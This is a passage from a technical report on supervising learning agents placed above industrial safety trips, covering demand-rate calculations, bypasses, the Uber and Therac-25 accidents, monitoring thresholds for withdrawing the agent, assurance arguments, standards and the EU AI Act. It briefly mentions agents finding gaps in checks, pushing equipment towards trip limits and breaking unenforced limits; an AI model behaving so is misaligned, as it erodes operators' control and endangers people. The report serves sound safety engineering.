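At ten demands a year, the simple calculation predicts 0.1 hazardous events a year. But the trip breaks only 0.02 times a year, and the first failed demand reveals the fault. If staff then repair the trip before restarting, each fault can cause at most one hazardous event. For demands that arrive at random at a rate $d$, the rate of hazardous events is

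$$h = \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1 - e^{-dT}}{dT}\right).$$

The part in brackets is the chance that a demand finds the fault before the next test does.

| Demands a year | Hazardous events a year, simple calculation | Hazardous events a year, if a failed demand leads to repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.018 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.020 |

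The two calculations diverge gradually, with no sharp change at one demand a year. Hokstad calls the usual division between low and high demand somewhat arbitrary in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, and derives a formula that treats demands as tests. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) found in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode* that the standard formulas for failure on demand remain usable at demand rates between low and high, but greatly overstate the risk.

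The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003), since replaced by a 2016 edition, explains the change. Above one demand a year, the hazard rate cannot exceed the rate at which the trip itself fails dangerously, so it is normally better to judge the trip by its failures per hour. In the example, this ceiling is 0.02 hazardous events a year, twenty times the original figure. An accident follows almost every time the trip breaks, so the trip is no longer a backup for rare events.

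Frequent demands also make testing less useful. At 0.1 demands a year, testing the example trip twice as often roughly halves the hazard rate. At ten demands a year, it lowers the rate by only about 11%, because a demand usually reveals the fault before the next test.

In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) examine a valve that must open to send excess gas to a flare. Using the simple formula, they calculate that the valve and its sensor need about 3.6 tests a year at two demands a year, and 36 at twenty. They consider such frequent testing unrealistic, partly because the tests wear out the equipment, and suggest giving some credit for successful responses to real demands.

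The change also affects hardware requirements. Lundteigen and colleagues explain that IEC 61511 allows a SIL 2 trip to have no redundant parts if it faces no more than one demand a year. Above that rate, the trip must keep working after one dangerous fault. An agent that raises the demand rate from 0.5 to 2 a year could therefore make a plant's trip non-compliant, even though its sensor, logic and valve have not changed.

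### Shared sensors and other common causes

The calculations so far assume that the trip's failures are unrelated to the demands. Suppose faults in a regulating loop cause 0.1 demands a year, and one fault in ten is a failure of a sensor that the trip also uses. Those sensor failures cause 0.01 demands a year that the trip cannot respond to. The other 0.09 demands add 0.0009 hazardous events a year, so the total is about 0.011 a year, about eleven times the rate with separate sensors.

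The IEC standard therefore does not allow a trip to share a device with ordinary control if the device's failure would also create a demand for the trip, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Separate sensors of the same type can still fail together if dirt clogs both, they lose a shared power supply or a technician calibrates both wrongly. The standard calls for designers to consider independence, diversity and physical separation together. For example, a pressure switch and an electronic temperature sensor are less likely to fail in the same way than two identical temperature sensors.

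A growing difference between the loop's sensor reading and the trip's is a sign of trouble, but if the two share a sensor, the records may look normal despite a fault. Engineers can look for shared parts on the wiring diagrams, then disconnect each sensor and power supply in turn during a shutdown and list everything that stops working.

The agent can also be a common cause of several demands at once. IEC 61511 requires designers to identify states that are safe separately but dangerous together, such as several relief valves discharging into one flare. Suppose six operators run six compressors, each with their own habits. An agent that replaces them all may learn one strategy and push every compressor towards its limit on the same hot afternoon. Each trip would work, but the flare might not handle all the gas. The warning sign is that the compressors' distances to their trip limits shrink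 together. The remedy is a fixed cap on how many compressors may run close to their limits at once.

### Loops that fight the agent or run out of range

Existing controllers can work against the agent. For example, an agent may cool a building's supply air to help one hot room, while heating loops in the other rooms warm the air again. An old optimisation program left running may also overwrite the agent's setpoints every few minutes. The signs are heating and cooling that run at the same time, or a setpoint that keeps returning to its old value. Only one controller should control each setpoint at a time, with a fixed order of priority when several send changes to it.

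A loop can also saturate, meaning its valve or motor has reached its maximum or minimum. Suppose a chiller's loop can normally cool the water by up to 2 °C a minute, and disturbances warm it by up to 1 °C a minute. To save energy, the agent runs so little equipment that the loop can cool the water by only 0.5 °C a minute. The worst disturbance then causes a net rise of 0.5 °C a minute, or 5 °C in ten minutes, even with the loop cooling at its maximum.

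Saturation matters for safety when a plant's risk calculation includes credit for the loop preventing demands. IEC allows designers to credit an ordinary control system with reducing a risk by a factor of less than ten, and notes that the same system may also cause the hazard. If designers credit a loop with a factor of five and the agent keeps that loop saturated, the real risk could be five times the calculated risk.

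When a control loop is saturated, its valve stays near 0% or 100% and its measurement never reaches the setpoint. The limit logic can prevent this by rejecting commands that would take the valve beyond, say, 90%. The loop also needs the usual protection against accumulating error while it is saturated.

### Nuisance trips and bypasses

A bypass stops a trip from acting, usually so that technicians can test or repair it without shutting down the plant. Staff may also bypass a trip because it keeps interrupting production. Some of these interruptions are spurious, such as when a loose wire causes a false high-pressure reading. Others are genuine and happen because the agent operates too close to the limit. An operator restarting a compressor for the third time in a week may see little difference between the two.

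If staff bypass a trip for a fraction $f$ of the time, its probability of failure on demand rises from $p$ to

$$p' = f + (1-f)\,p.$$

Bypassing the trip for eight hours a week raises the chance that it fails when needed from 1% to 5.7%. At 0.8 demands a year, that gives 0.046 hazardous events a year, 46 times the original 0.001. The true figure could be higher because staff are most likely to bypass the trip when it acts most often.

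Staff should investigate the cause of repeated trips before considering a bypass. IEC requires designers to state how many spurious trips are acceptable, protect bypass switches with a key or password, and make sure operators know when a bypass is active. A plant with a learning agent also needs a rule that the agent loses control of the affected equipment while a bypass is active. Otherwise the plant relies on the agent alone to avoid the hazard.

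### The emergency brakes in Uber's test car

Two accident investigations show what can happen when a layer of protection is missing. Neither accident involved reinforcement learning, so the investigations are not evidence about learning agents.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own driving computer. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in its accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), that the probable cause was the human operator looking at a phone instead of the road.

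The car's factory-installed automatic emergency braking stayed active when a person drove but switched off whenever Uber's computer took over. Volvo and Uber disabled it then because they considered the two systems incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the car's brake module had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them.

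Uber's computer replaced only part of what the Volvo system could do. It detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching between classifying the pedestrian as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each switch erased its record of the pedestrian's earlier movements. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held back from braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. By then, the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision, so it sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

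Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with the factory braking active. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in track tests by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, the same model also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash, which shows how long a missing layer can go unnoticed.

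When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. Engineers installing a supervisory agent can look for the same problem by testing every trip and interlock with the agent in control. Testing the Uber car in manual mode would not have revealed the fault, because the emergency braking was available in that mode.

### The interlocks missing from the Therac-25

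The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) traced a long series of technical and organisational failures, including the loss of protections that an earlier machine had.

The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Producing X-rays took a beam current about 100 times higher, so a metal target and a filter had to be in front of the beam. A rotating turntable moved them into place. An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks. AECL chose not to duplicate all of that hardware in the Therac-25 and relied more on software to check the machine.

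The Therac-20, a radiation therapy machine, contained the same software error that investigators later linked to deaths at a clinic in Tyler, Texas. Its interlocks prevented injuries, so nobody discovered the error until after the accidents with the newer Therac-25. A protection can hide a fault in the layer above it for years, and the fault becomes dangerous when someone removes the protection. Plant staff should investigate each time a trip or interlock overrides the layer above it, even if no harm resulted.

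The Therac-25 stopped so often that its operators had also learned to ignore its warnings. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. After many of the machine's stops, the operator could resume treatment with a single key press, up to five times. At a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine stopped and displayed "no dose", and the operator pressed the key to continue. This happened four more times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with about 200 in a typical single treatment.

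Leveson and Turner explain that an unspread, high-current electron beam saturated the chambers that measured the dose, so the chambers indicated a low dose during an overdose. AECL's safety analysis before the accidents had excluded software errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion. AECL eventually added a separate hardware circuit that stopped the beam after a single excessive pulse. Leveson and Turner advise other engineers "not to remove standard hardware interlocks when adding computer control".

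### Maintenance after training

Technicians retune loops, recalibrate sensors and replace valves long after an agent has finished training. The agent may then send commands that suited the old equipment, and the checks on those commands may also be out of date.

In the earlier pressure example, with a trip at 100 and setpoints from 60 to 80, making the agent wait one full oscillation between commands kept the worst peak at 92.3. Now suppose a technician reduces the loop's derivative term because it amplifies sensor noise, and the damping ratio falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The overshoot fraction $q$ rises from 0.53 to 0.73, and the worst peak becomes

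$$80 + \frac{20q}{1-q^3} = 103.8.$$

The agent can now trip the plant while obeying every rule. A single step from 60 to 80 peaks at only 94.6, so the technician's test might not show the problem.

Existing safety procedures may not catch such a change. IEC normally requires a full test after any change to a trip system's logic, but a regulating loop is not part of the trip system. The plant therefore needs a list of every loop setting, sensor calibration, limit and timer that the agent and its checks depend on. Software can compare the current settings with this list and return control to the old program if they differ. Engineers should then retest the lower layer and recalculate the command limits before returning control to the agent.

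A physical change, such as a new valve, may not alter any stored setting, but it shows up as a sudden increase in the agent's prediction errors for one piece of equipment. Technicians can also leave a trip bypassed by mistake after maintenance, so they should confirm that every bypass is off before handing the equipment back.

### Network links to the safety system

An agent may need to know which trips are active, and a network link can supply this information. If the link also accepts commands, a software fault or an intruder on the agent's computer could change a trip limit or activate a bypass. The trip would still have its own sensor and valve, but it would no longer be independent of the agent.

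Under IEC's test of independence, programming access to the ordinary functions must also not be able to make a safety function fail dangerously. If operators select bypasses in the ordinary control system, which then sends them to the safety system, the control system itself may become safety-related. The standard also calls for write protection on configurable sensors and notes that programming panels may have to be disconnected during normal operation. The 2016 edition added cyber security to the risks plant owners must consider.

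The safest link carries data out of the safety system and nothing back in. Where staff need to change settings, they can use a separate connection that is unlocked only during authorised work. An unexplained change in the trip system's settings is a reason to withdraw the agent at once. Engineers should also test that the safety system rejects commands sent from the agent's account, and repeat the test after every network change.

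### What to monitor and when to withdraw the agent

Plants that follow IEC 61511 should already have some of the necessary records. Grone quotes the 2016 edition, which requires owners to monitor the demand rate on each safety function, the causes of demands, and the causes and frequency of spurious trips. The thresholds below are examples for a plant that expects 0.1 demands a year on a given trip. Each plant should set its own thresholds before the agent takes control.

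| Quantity | What a change may mean | Example threshold for withdrawing the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides per day | The agent relies on the checks, or the plant has changed | Twice the rate during the narrow-control stage, for three days in a row |
| Distance to trip limits | The agent is using up the safety margin | A 30-day average more than 0.5 standard deviations closer than under the old controller |
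| Demand rate | The trip acts more often than its designers assumed | One demand that the agent caused, or two from any cause within a year |
| Active bypasses | A hazard has lost its protection | Any bypass of a trip on equipment that the agent controls |
| Time in fallback | The agent often fails or runs out of permitted commands | More than 5% of the month |

If the true rate were still 0.1 demands per year, two or more demands would occur in only 0.5% of years. But if the agent had raised the rate to 0.8, they would still occur in only about 19% of years, so the count from all causes would usually miss the problem. The distance to the limit is a more sensitive measure. In the compressor example, the average of 30 daily peaks has a standard error of about 0.18 °C if the days are independent, so a rise of 0.6 °C is fairly easy to detect. Engineers should compare days with similar weather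 and load, because otherwise a heatwave could look like a fault in the agent.

A sudden fall in overrides also needs an explanation. The agent may have improved, but someone may also have disabled the check, or the agent may have found a gap in it. Isolating the equipment and then sending a command that the check should reject will show whether the check still works.

Software on a separate computer should withdraw the agent automatically when a bypass becomes active or the agent crosses another threshold. The agent should return only under the reinstatement rules given earlier, and with a narrower range of commands.

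## What can be claimed about the reliability of the whole system

A developer who calls a plant with a learning agent reliable may mean that nobody gets hurt, that the plant keeps running, that it does its job well or that the agent does what its operators expect. Each claim needs its own evidence, and a safety certificate for the equipment beneath the agent supports only part of the claim that nobody gets hurt.

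| Claim | In a chiller plant | What a certified trip contributes | New evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is prevented | Ice does not burst the evaporator's tubes | A known failure rate for the device | Demand rate, independence and trip timing with the agent in control |
| The plant stays available | The building has chilled water when it needs it | Nothing, and each trip interrupts cooling | Records of trips, restarts and time in fallback |
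| The task is done well | Cooling uses less energy than under the old rules | Nothing | A matched comparison with the old controller |
| The agent behaves predictably | Operators can tell a fault from an unusual decision | Nothing | Tests in rare conditions, override logs and operators' reasons for stopping the agent |

Suppose an agent drives a chiller into its freeze cut-out once a day, and staff need two hours to restart it. The cut-out prevents ice every time, but the building has no cooling for 8% of the day. The plant is safe but unreliable, and it is less safe than its designers intended because the cut-out has to act far more often than they assumed.

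In a clinic, the loss of cooling could itself harm people, so a claim about availability is also a safety claim, and the freeze cut-out cannot support it.

### An assurance argument for one chiller

Safety engineers often set out their reasoning as a tree, with the main claim at the top, the claims it depends on under it and the evidence at the bottom. The tree below uses the earlier example of a trip that has to act 0.1 times a year and fails once in 100 demands.

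- Top claim: with the agent in control, ice damages the evaporator no more than 0.001 times a year.
  - A. The agent cannot interfere with the cut-out.
    - A1. The agent's account cannot change the cut-out's limit, bypass or software. Evidence: the safety system rejected test commands from that account.
    - A2. No single fault disables both the control loop and the cut-out. Evidence: engineers disconnected each sensor and power supply in turn.
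  - B. The limits are sufficient.
    - B1. The cut-out acts in time at the fastest cooling rate the agent can cause. Evidence: measured cooling rates and response times.
    - B2. The cut-out has to act no more than 0.1 times a year. Evidence: tests of the loop, a worst-case calculation for the command limits, and the daily distance to the trip limit.
  - C. The cut-out fails no more than once in 100 demands. Evidence: the device's certificate, yearly tests and the record of bypasses.

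The top claim depends on all five claims beneath it. The certificate appears only under C, where it still needs support from tests and bypass records.

B2 is usually the weakest point because the demand rate depends on what the agent does. Engineers can strengthen it by tightening the command limits until no permitted sequence of commands reaches the cut-out under the expected disturbances. The claim then depends on the list of disturbances rather than on the policy.

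They can also cap the demand rate with a fixed rule. If staff withdraw the agent for two years after each demand it causes, the agent can cause at most 0.5 demands a year in the long run. With 0.1 a year from other causes, the total is at most 0.6, so a cut-out that fails once in 600 demands would meet the target. This rule requires a better cut-out, but it works without a prediction of how the agent will behave.

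Other hazards need their own trees. A tree for overheated rooms would have nothing under C unless the building has an independent device that keeps enough chillers running.

### Parts that depend on one another

Arguments that each part of a system is reliable do not automatically show that the whole system is. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this with a small ground rover. One component chose destinations and another steered towards them, and each had a trusted backup controller.

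When the battery ran low, the planning component sent the rover back to the last charging station. This works only if the steering component can get it there on the remaining power. If the rover left the station fully charged and has used 40% of its battery, the steering component must guarantee that the return trip will use no more than another 40%. Its backup did this by limiting the energy for the return trip to the energy used on the way out. Its main controller gave no such guarantee, so both components had to switch to their backups together.

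Phan and colleagues use a standard rule to combine such guarantees:

$$\frac{\langle p \rangle\, M_1\, \langle q \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle p \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, (M_1 \parallel M_2)\, \langle q \rangle}$$

If component $M_1$ ensures $q$ whenever $p$ holds, and component $M_2$ always ensures $p$, then the two together always ensure $q$. For the rover, $q$ is that the battery never runs out, and $p$ is that the energy for the return trip stays within its limit.

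A chiller plant can fail in a similar way. Suppose the agent crashes just after switching off a chiller. The watchdog returns control to the old rules, which command a restart, but the timer that prevents frequent switching blocks it for up to two hours. The building overheats even though the watchdog, the rules and the timer all work correctly. Nothing guarantees that enough chillers are always running for the old rules to take over. A fixed minimum number of running chillers would guarantee this.

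Phan and colleagues proved that the rover never runs out of power and never hits a stationary obstacle. They treated on-time visits to every destination as a separate property, because a rover that stays at its charging station satisfies the first two.

### What 2,000 hours without a violation can show

Zhan and colleagues saw no violations of the temperature limits in over 2,000 hours of data-centre cooling. To see what such a record can prove, suppose that each hour has the same small probability $p$ of a violation and that the hours are independent. The probability of seeing none in $n$ hours is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

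$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 2,000 hours, this upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.0015 per hour. The true rate may be far lower, but the record alone cannot rule out 13 violations a year. One violation in that period would have raised the bound to about 0.0024 per hour.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, sets failure rates for safety functions that have to act often or continuously:

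| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed to show the highest permitted rate | In years |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 300,000 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 3 million | 340 |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 30 million | 3,400 |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 300 million | 34,000 |

The bound from the trial is 150 times the highest rate that SIL 1 permits. The comparison is approximate, because exceeding a temperature limit in a server room is not the same as a dangerous failure. But it shows that no trial of ordinary length could support a SIL claim for an agent.

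Treating the hours as independent is also optimistic, because violations are likely to cluster during a heatwave or after a pump fails. If conditions stay much the same for a week at a time, 2,000 hours amount to about 12 independent observations, and the upper bound on the chance of a violation in any week becomes 22%.

Trial conditions also have to resemble those in later use. ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report adopted in India as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), calls this a key assumption of statistical evaluation. It suggests including rare but serious events in tests more often than they occur in reality. In a simulator, for example, engineers can combine a heatwave with a pump failure in every second run. This gives much better evidence about that combination, but none about events that nobody thought to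 simulate.

Retraining further weakens the evidence from failure-free operation. The agent in the trials by Luo and colleagues learned from new data every day, so three months of operation tested dozens of slightly different policies. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free hours restarts whenever the policy changes.

An independent trip can meet a much stricter target because engineers have better ways to test it. They can send it a false high reading and see within seconds whether it acts. They can also pool failure records from identical devices. Ten thousand pressure switches, for example, provide 87.6 million hours of experience in a year. Agents trained at different sites are not identical, so engineers cannot pool their records in the same way.

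The trip also limits the harm from a bad policy. If the trip is fast and independent, and staff repair it after any failed demand, hazardous events happen no more often than the trip fails, which was about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour in the earlier calculation. The claim about preventing the hazard therefore has to be based on the independent safety function.

Field records of the agent are still useful for estimating the demand rate. Three years without a demand would support a claim of no more than one demand a year, with 95% confidence. Supporting the figure of 0.1 a year in the chiller's tree at the same confidence would take 30 years without a demand.

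### Hazard analysis of a neural-network flight controller

An assurance argument can overlook failures that nobody thought of, so engineers need a systematic way to look for them. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) describes such a search for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network trained by reinforcement learning would fly a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The wingman would be a modified F-16 or Learjet with a safety pilot on board.

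Three protections would limit the network:

- A filter would change its commands as little as possible to avoid the lead aircraft and stay in the permitted airspace.
- An envelope monitor would give control to the safety pilot if a quantity such as airspeed or angle of attack passed a limit.
- The safety pilot could take over at any time.

The team began with five kinds of loss: injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission. They then listed six hazards. Four could cause injury or damage: flying too close to something, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace and manoeuvring too violently. The other two, losing the test data and not carrying out the planned flight, led only to a failed mission.

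This separates safety from performance, but the two still affect each other. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a failed test means another flight, which exposes the pilots to more risk. Similarly, frequent trips at a plant mean more restarts, which add risk.

The team then asked, for each signal between the parts of the system, what would happen if it was wrong, missing, too early, too late or of the wrong duration. The table gives some of the results.

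| Fault | Possible consequence | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft's position estimate is wrong | The network and the filter both act on it and fly too close | The safety pilot checks the instruments and looks outside |
| The network stops sending commands | The filter has no command to check | The filter uses the last command, or continues the current manoeuvre if there is none |
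| The filter cannot find a safe command | An unsafe command reaches the aircraft | The filter reports an error and control switches to the pilot |
| One part sends speed in feet per second and the next expects knots | The aircraft flies at the wrong speed | All parts follow an agreed format and units |
| Someone switches the filter back on when the aircraft is already too close | The filter starts in a situation it may be unable to correct | The control panel checks the distance and warns the crew first |

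The first row shows that a single sensor error could get past both automatic protections, which would not be apparent from a diagram of the three protections. The network, the filter and the envelope monitor all receive the same data about the aircraft's position and motion, so an error in that data can make both the network and the filter respond wrongly, even though their software is separate. The envelope monitor may not help, because it checks how the wingman is flying and not its distance from the lead aircraft. The remaining protection is the pilot's view through the window, which an unmanned version would not have.

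The team also listed "soft" constraints, such as staying out of the lead aircraft's turbulent wake and keeping it in the safety pilot's view. Training would encourage the network to respect these constraints, but the filter would not enforce them. The requirements therefore include telling the pilot that the filter does not protect against such violations. The temperature limits on the simulated gas platform were likewise encouraged in training but not enforced, and the agent there broke them.

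Hobbs and colleagues listed requirements but did not give a failure rate. They postponed specifying how often the filter may miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily, how fast it must run and how much sensor noise it must tolerate. Several safeguards consist of following a contingency plan that someone still has to write. An engineer could use the analysis to decide which claims to include in an assurance argument, but would need evidence from tests to support them.

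### Standards for functional safety and aviation

IEC 61511 deals with the problem by separating control from safety. A plant owner who does not want to build the ordinary control system to the standard must keep that system separate enough that it cannot compromise the trip system. An agent that sends setpoints is part of the ordinary control system, so it needs no SIL of its own as long as that separation holds.

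ISO/IEC TR 5469 looks more closely at the agent. It sorts uses of AI into four levels:

- Level A: the AI is part of a safety-related system.
- Level B: engineers use the AI only while developing such a system.
- Level C: the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly.
- Level D: the AI has no effect on the safety function, because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour.

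The report's example of Level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A supervisory agent can usually change that rate even if it shares no sensors with the trip and has no access to the trip's settings. To argue for Level D, a developer would also need fixed limits that keep the agent from changing the demand rate significantly.

The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Class I can follow existing safety standards, Class II needs additional methods, and Class III had no known adequate methods when the report came out in 2024. Deep learning models usually fall into Class II or III. Developers can apply the usual methods of risk reduction around any class at Level D, but a Class III agent at Level C has no recognised route to approval under this scheme.

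The scheme also allows learning during operation only at Level D. An agent like the one Luo and colleagues retrained every day would therefore have to qualify for Level D or stop learning once in service.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 offers only guidance, but its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, the scope of Part 1 includes using conventional safety functions to protect a system that uses AI, as when a supervisory agent operates above existing safety controllers. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples. The comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

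The aviation standard ASTM F3269 covers the same basic arrangement. The first edition (2017) applied to unmanned aircraft, and the 2021 edition applies to aircraft more generally. The standard describes how to take a complex function that engineers cannot fully verify and surround it with simpler parts that they can: a monitor, a switch and a recovery function. As in Simplex, the safety claim depends on these simpler parts.

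### Guidance for industrial plants

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies, including some from six other countries. Operational technology is the computers that control physical equipment. The guidance advises plant owners to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and to decide in advance how poorly an AI system must perform before they do so. It also advises them to add the AI's new failure modes to their existing safety procedures.

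The agencies are most cautious about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these plants. In simulation, Rosenthal placed such a model above fixed limits and independent trips. This arrangement is compatible with the agencies' advice if those lower layers make every safety decision.

CISA also advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, but involving a human in every decision is impractical for a supervisory agent that acts every five minutes. A workable compromise is to let the agent act alone within narrow limits and require human approval for anything outside them. CISA similarly recommends safety thresholds at which a person has to intervene.

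CISA also prefers systems that send data out of the plant without giving the AI permanent access back in. This works for an agent that advises operators, but a cloud-based agent that sends setpoints needs some route into the plant. Running the agent on site would avoid the outside connection. Alternatively, a small local program can fetch and check the proposed setpoints, so the cloud service never connects directly to the control system.

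### The EU's term "safety component"

The European Union's AI Act places its main technical requirements on "high-risk" systems. For industrial equipment, the classification often depends on whether the AI is a safety component. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, which amended the Act in July 2026, a component qualifies if either its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or its failure may endanger them.

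The amendment exempts AI used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation, unless the system's failure would endanger health and safety. An energy-saving agent seems to fit that use, but a developer cannot exempt it just by calling it an optimiser.

The developer's description can still bring an agent into the category. According to a recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider determines the system's intended purpose. An agent sold as a way to prevent overheating could therefore count as a safety component, even if its main effect is to save energy.

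The amended articles do not specify whether to judge the agent's failure with or without the protections beneath it. On one reading, the failure endangers nobody if a faulty agent would freeze an unprotected chiller but an independent cut-out reliably stops it. A stricter reading would consider what the agent could do if the cut-out also failed. The first reading better fits an arrangement with independent protections, but a developer who relies on it needs evidence for every branch of the assurance argument.

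The European Commission issued draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI in May 2026, before the amendment became law. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the Commission's test based on the consequences of failure can include systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

A safety component is high-risk only if it also falls into an area the Act covers. One area is the operation of critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Another is products that need an outside assessment under certain EU safety laws. According to the law firm Cooley, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure and the other stand-alone uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

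Most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission has to add requirements for AI safety components to the EU's machinery law.

The table applies these texts to four invented cases. The classifications are interpretations, and a regulator could disagree.

| Arrangement | Level in ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Safety component under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
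| An agent saves energy above independent cut-outs, and fixed limits keep the demand rate within the design assumption | Arguably D | Probably not |
| The same agent can push the plant towards its trips more often | C | Depends on whether the trips count when judging its failure |
| An agent alone decides how many chillers cool a clinic | In effect A, because nothing else prevents overheating | Probably, because its failure could harm patients |
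| An agent sets a trip's limit or decides when to trip | A | Yes, because of its purpose |

An agent can also change category after installation without being modified. If staff bypass the freeze cut-out and leave the agent running, the first case in the table becomes much more like the third.

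## What is given up in generality and performance

Existing controllers limit both the harm a supervisory agent can do and the performance it can achieve. Engineers also have to repeat much of the safety work at every new site, and a more capable agent may behave in ways that the existing protections have never had to handle.

### How much performance the layer costs

The performance loss is the best return without the existing controllers and limits minus the best return with them:

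$$L = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{layer}}} J(\pi).$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy, $\Pi$ contains every policy that could drive the equipment, and $\Pi_{\text{layer}}$ contains those that an agent can produce through the existing layer. The loss cannot be negative, because an unrestricted policy could copy what the layer does.

Suppose a cooling plant's power use in kilowatts depends on its water setpoint $r$ in °C:

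$$P(r) = 150 + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - 13)^2.$$

The old rules hold the water at 7 °C and use 168 kW. An unrestricted agent would choose 13 °C and use 150 kW. If the limit logic accepts nothing above 11 °C, the agent can reduce power use only to 152 kW. The limit therefore reduces the savings from 18 kW to 16 kW.

Part of that loss may be unavoidable. If the building becomes too damp when the water is above 12 °C, no acceptable controller can use less than 150.5 kW. Preventing damp would then account for 0.5 kW of the loss, and the extra degree of caution in the limit logic for the other 1.5 kW. Engineers could recover the 1.5 kW by finding the real limit.

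A slow loop also reduces performance by delaying the agent's changes. Suppose electricity is cheap for ten minutes, and the agent lowers the setpoint to store extra cold water. If the loop's time constant is also ten minutes, the average temperature drop over that period is only 37% of the drop requested. The agent can compensate by requesting colder water than it needs, but only within the command limits.

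Measuring $L$ directly on a working plant would require removing its protections, so the evidence is indirect. In the CIRCLES simulations, the agent that sent only cruise control settings saved as much fuel as the one that commanded acceleration. The simulated drones of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues scored slightly lower with a filter than without one, partly because of the flight limits themselves. At Google's data centres and the Trane sites, people could reduce the loss by relaxing limits without removing any controller.

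Limits on timing can also reduce performance less than they first appear to. Some cooling equipment accepts a new command only every few hours. *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* works within this restriction by using separate agents to control the fast and slow actions. In simulation, this used less energy than existing methods and kept the chillers within their safe bounds.

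### When a safety filter costs nothing

The loss from overcautious limits can in theory fall to zero. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues study a perfect filter. It passes every command after which the plant can still stay safe forever, and it replaces any other command with one that meets this condition. If $A$ is the set of all commands, $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the safe ones in state $s$, and $\phi$ the filter, then

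$$\{\phi(s, a) : a \in A\} = A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

The agent can therefore still cause every safe action, but no unsafe ones. Choosing the best command through the filter becomes the same problem as choosing the best safe action, so the best possible return is the same for both. An algorithm that would learn the best policy without a filter will also learn the best safe policy with one, given enough training.

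The theorem compares the agent with the best safe policy. In the cooling example, a perfect filter would recover the 1.5 kW lost to extra caution, but not the 0.5 kW due to damp. The theorem also assumes a fixed list of possible commands. An agent that can send only setpoints can match the best safe policy that sends setpoints, but it can't make a slow control loop faster.

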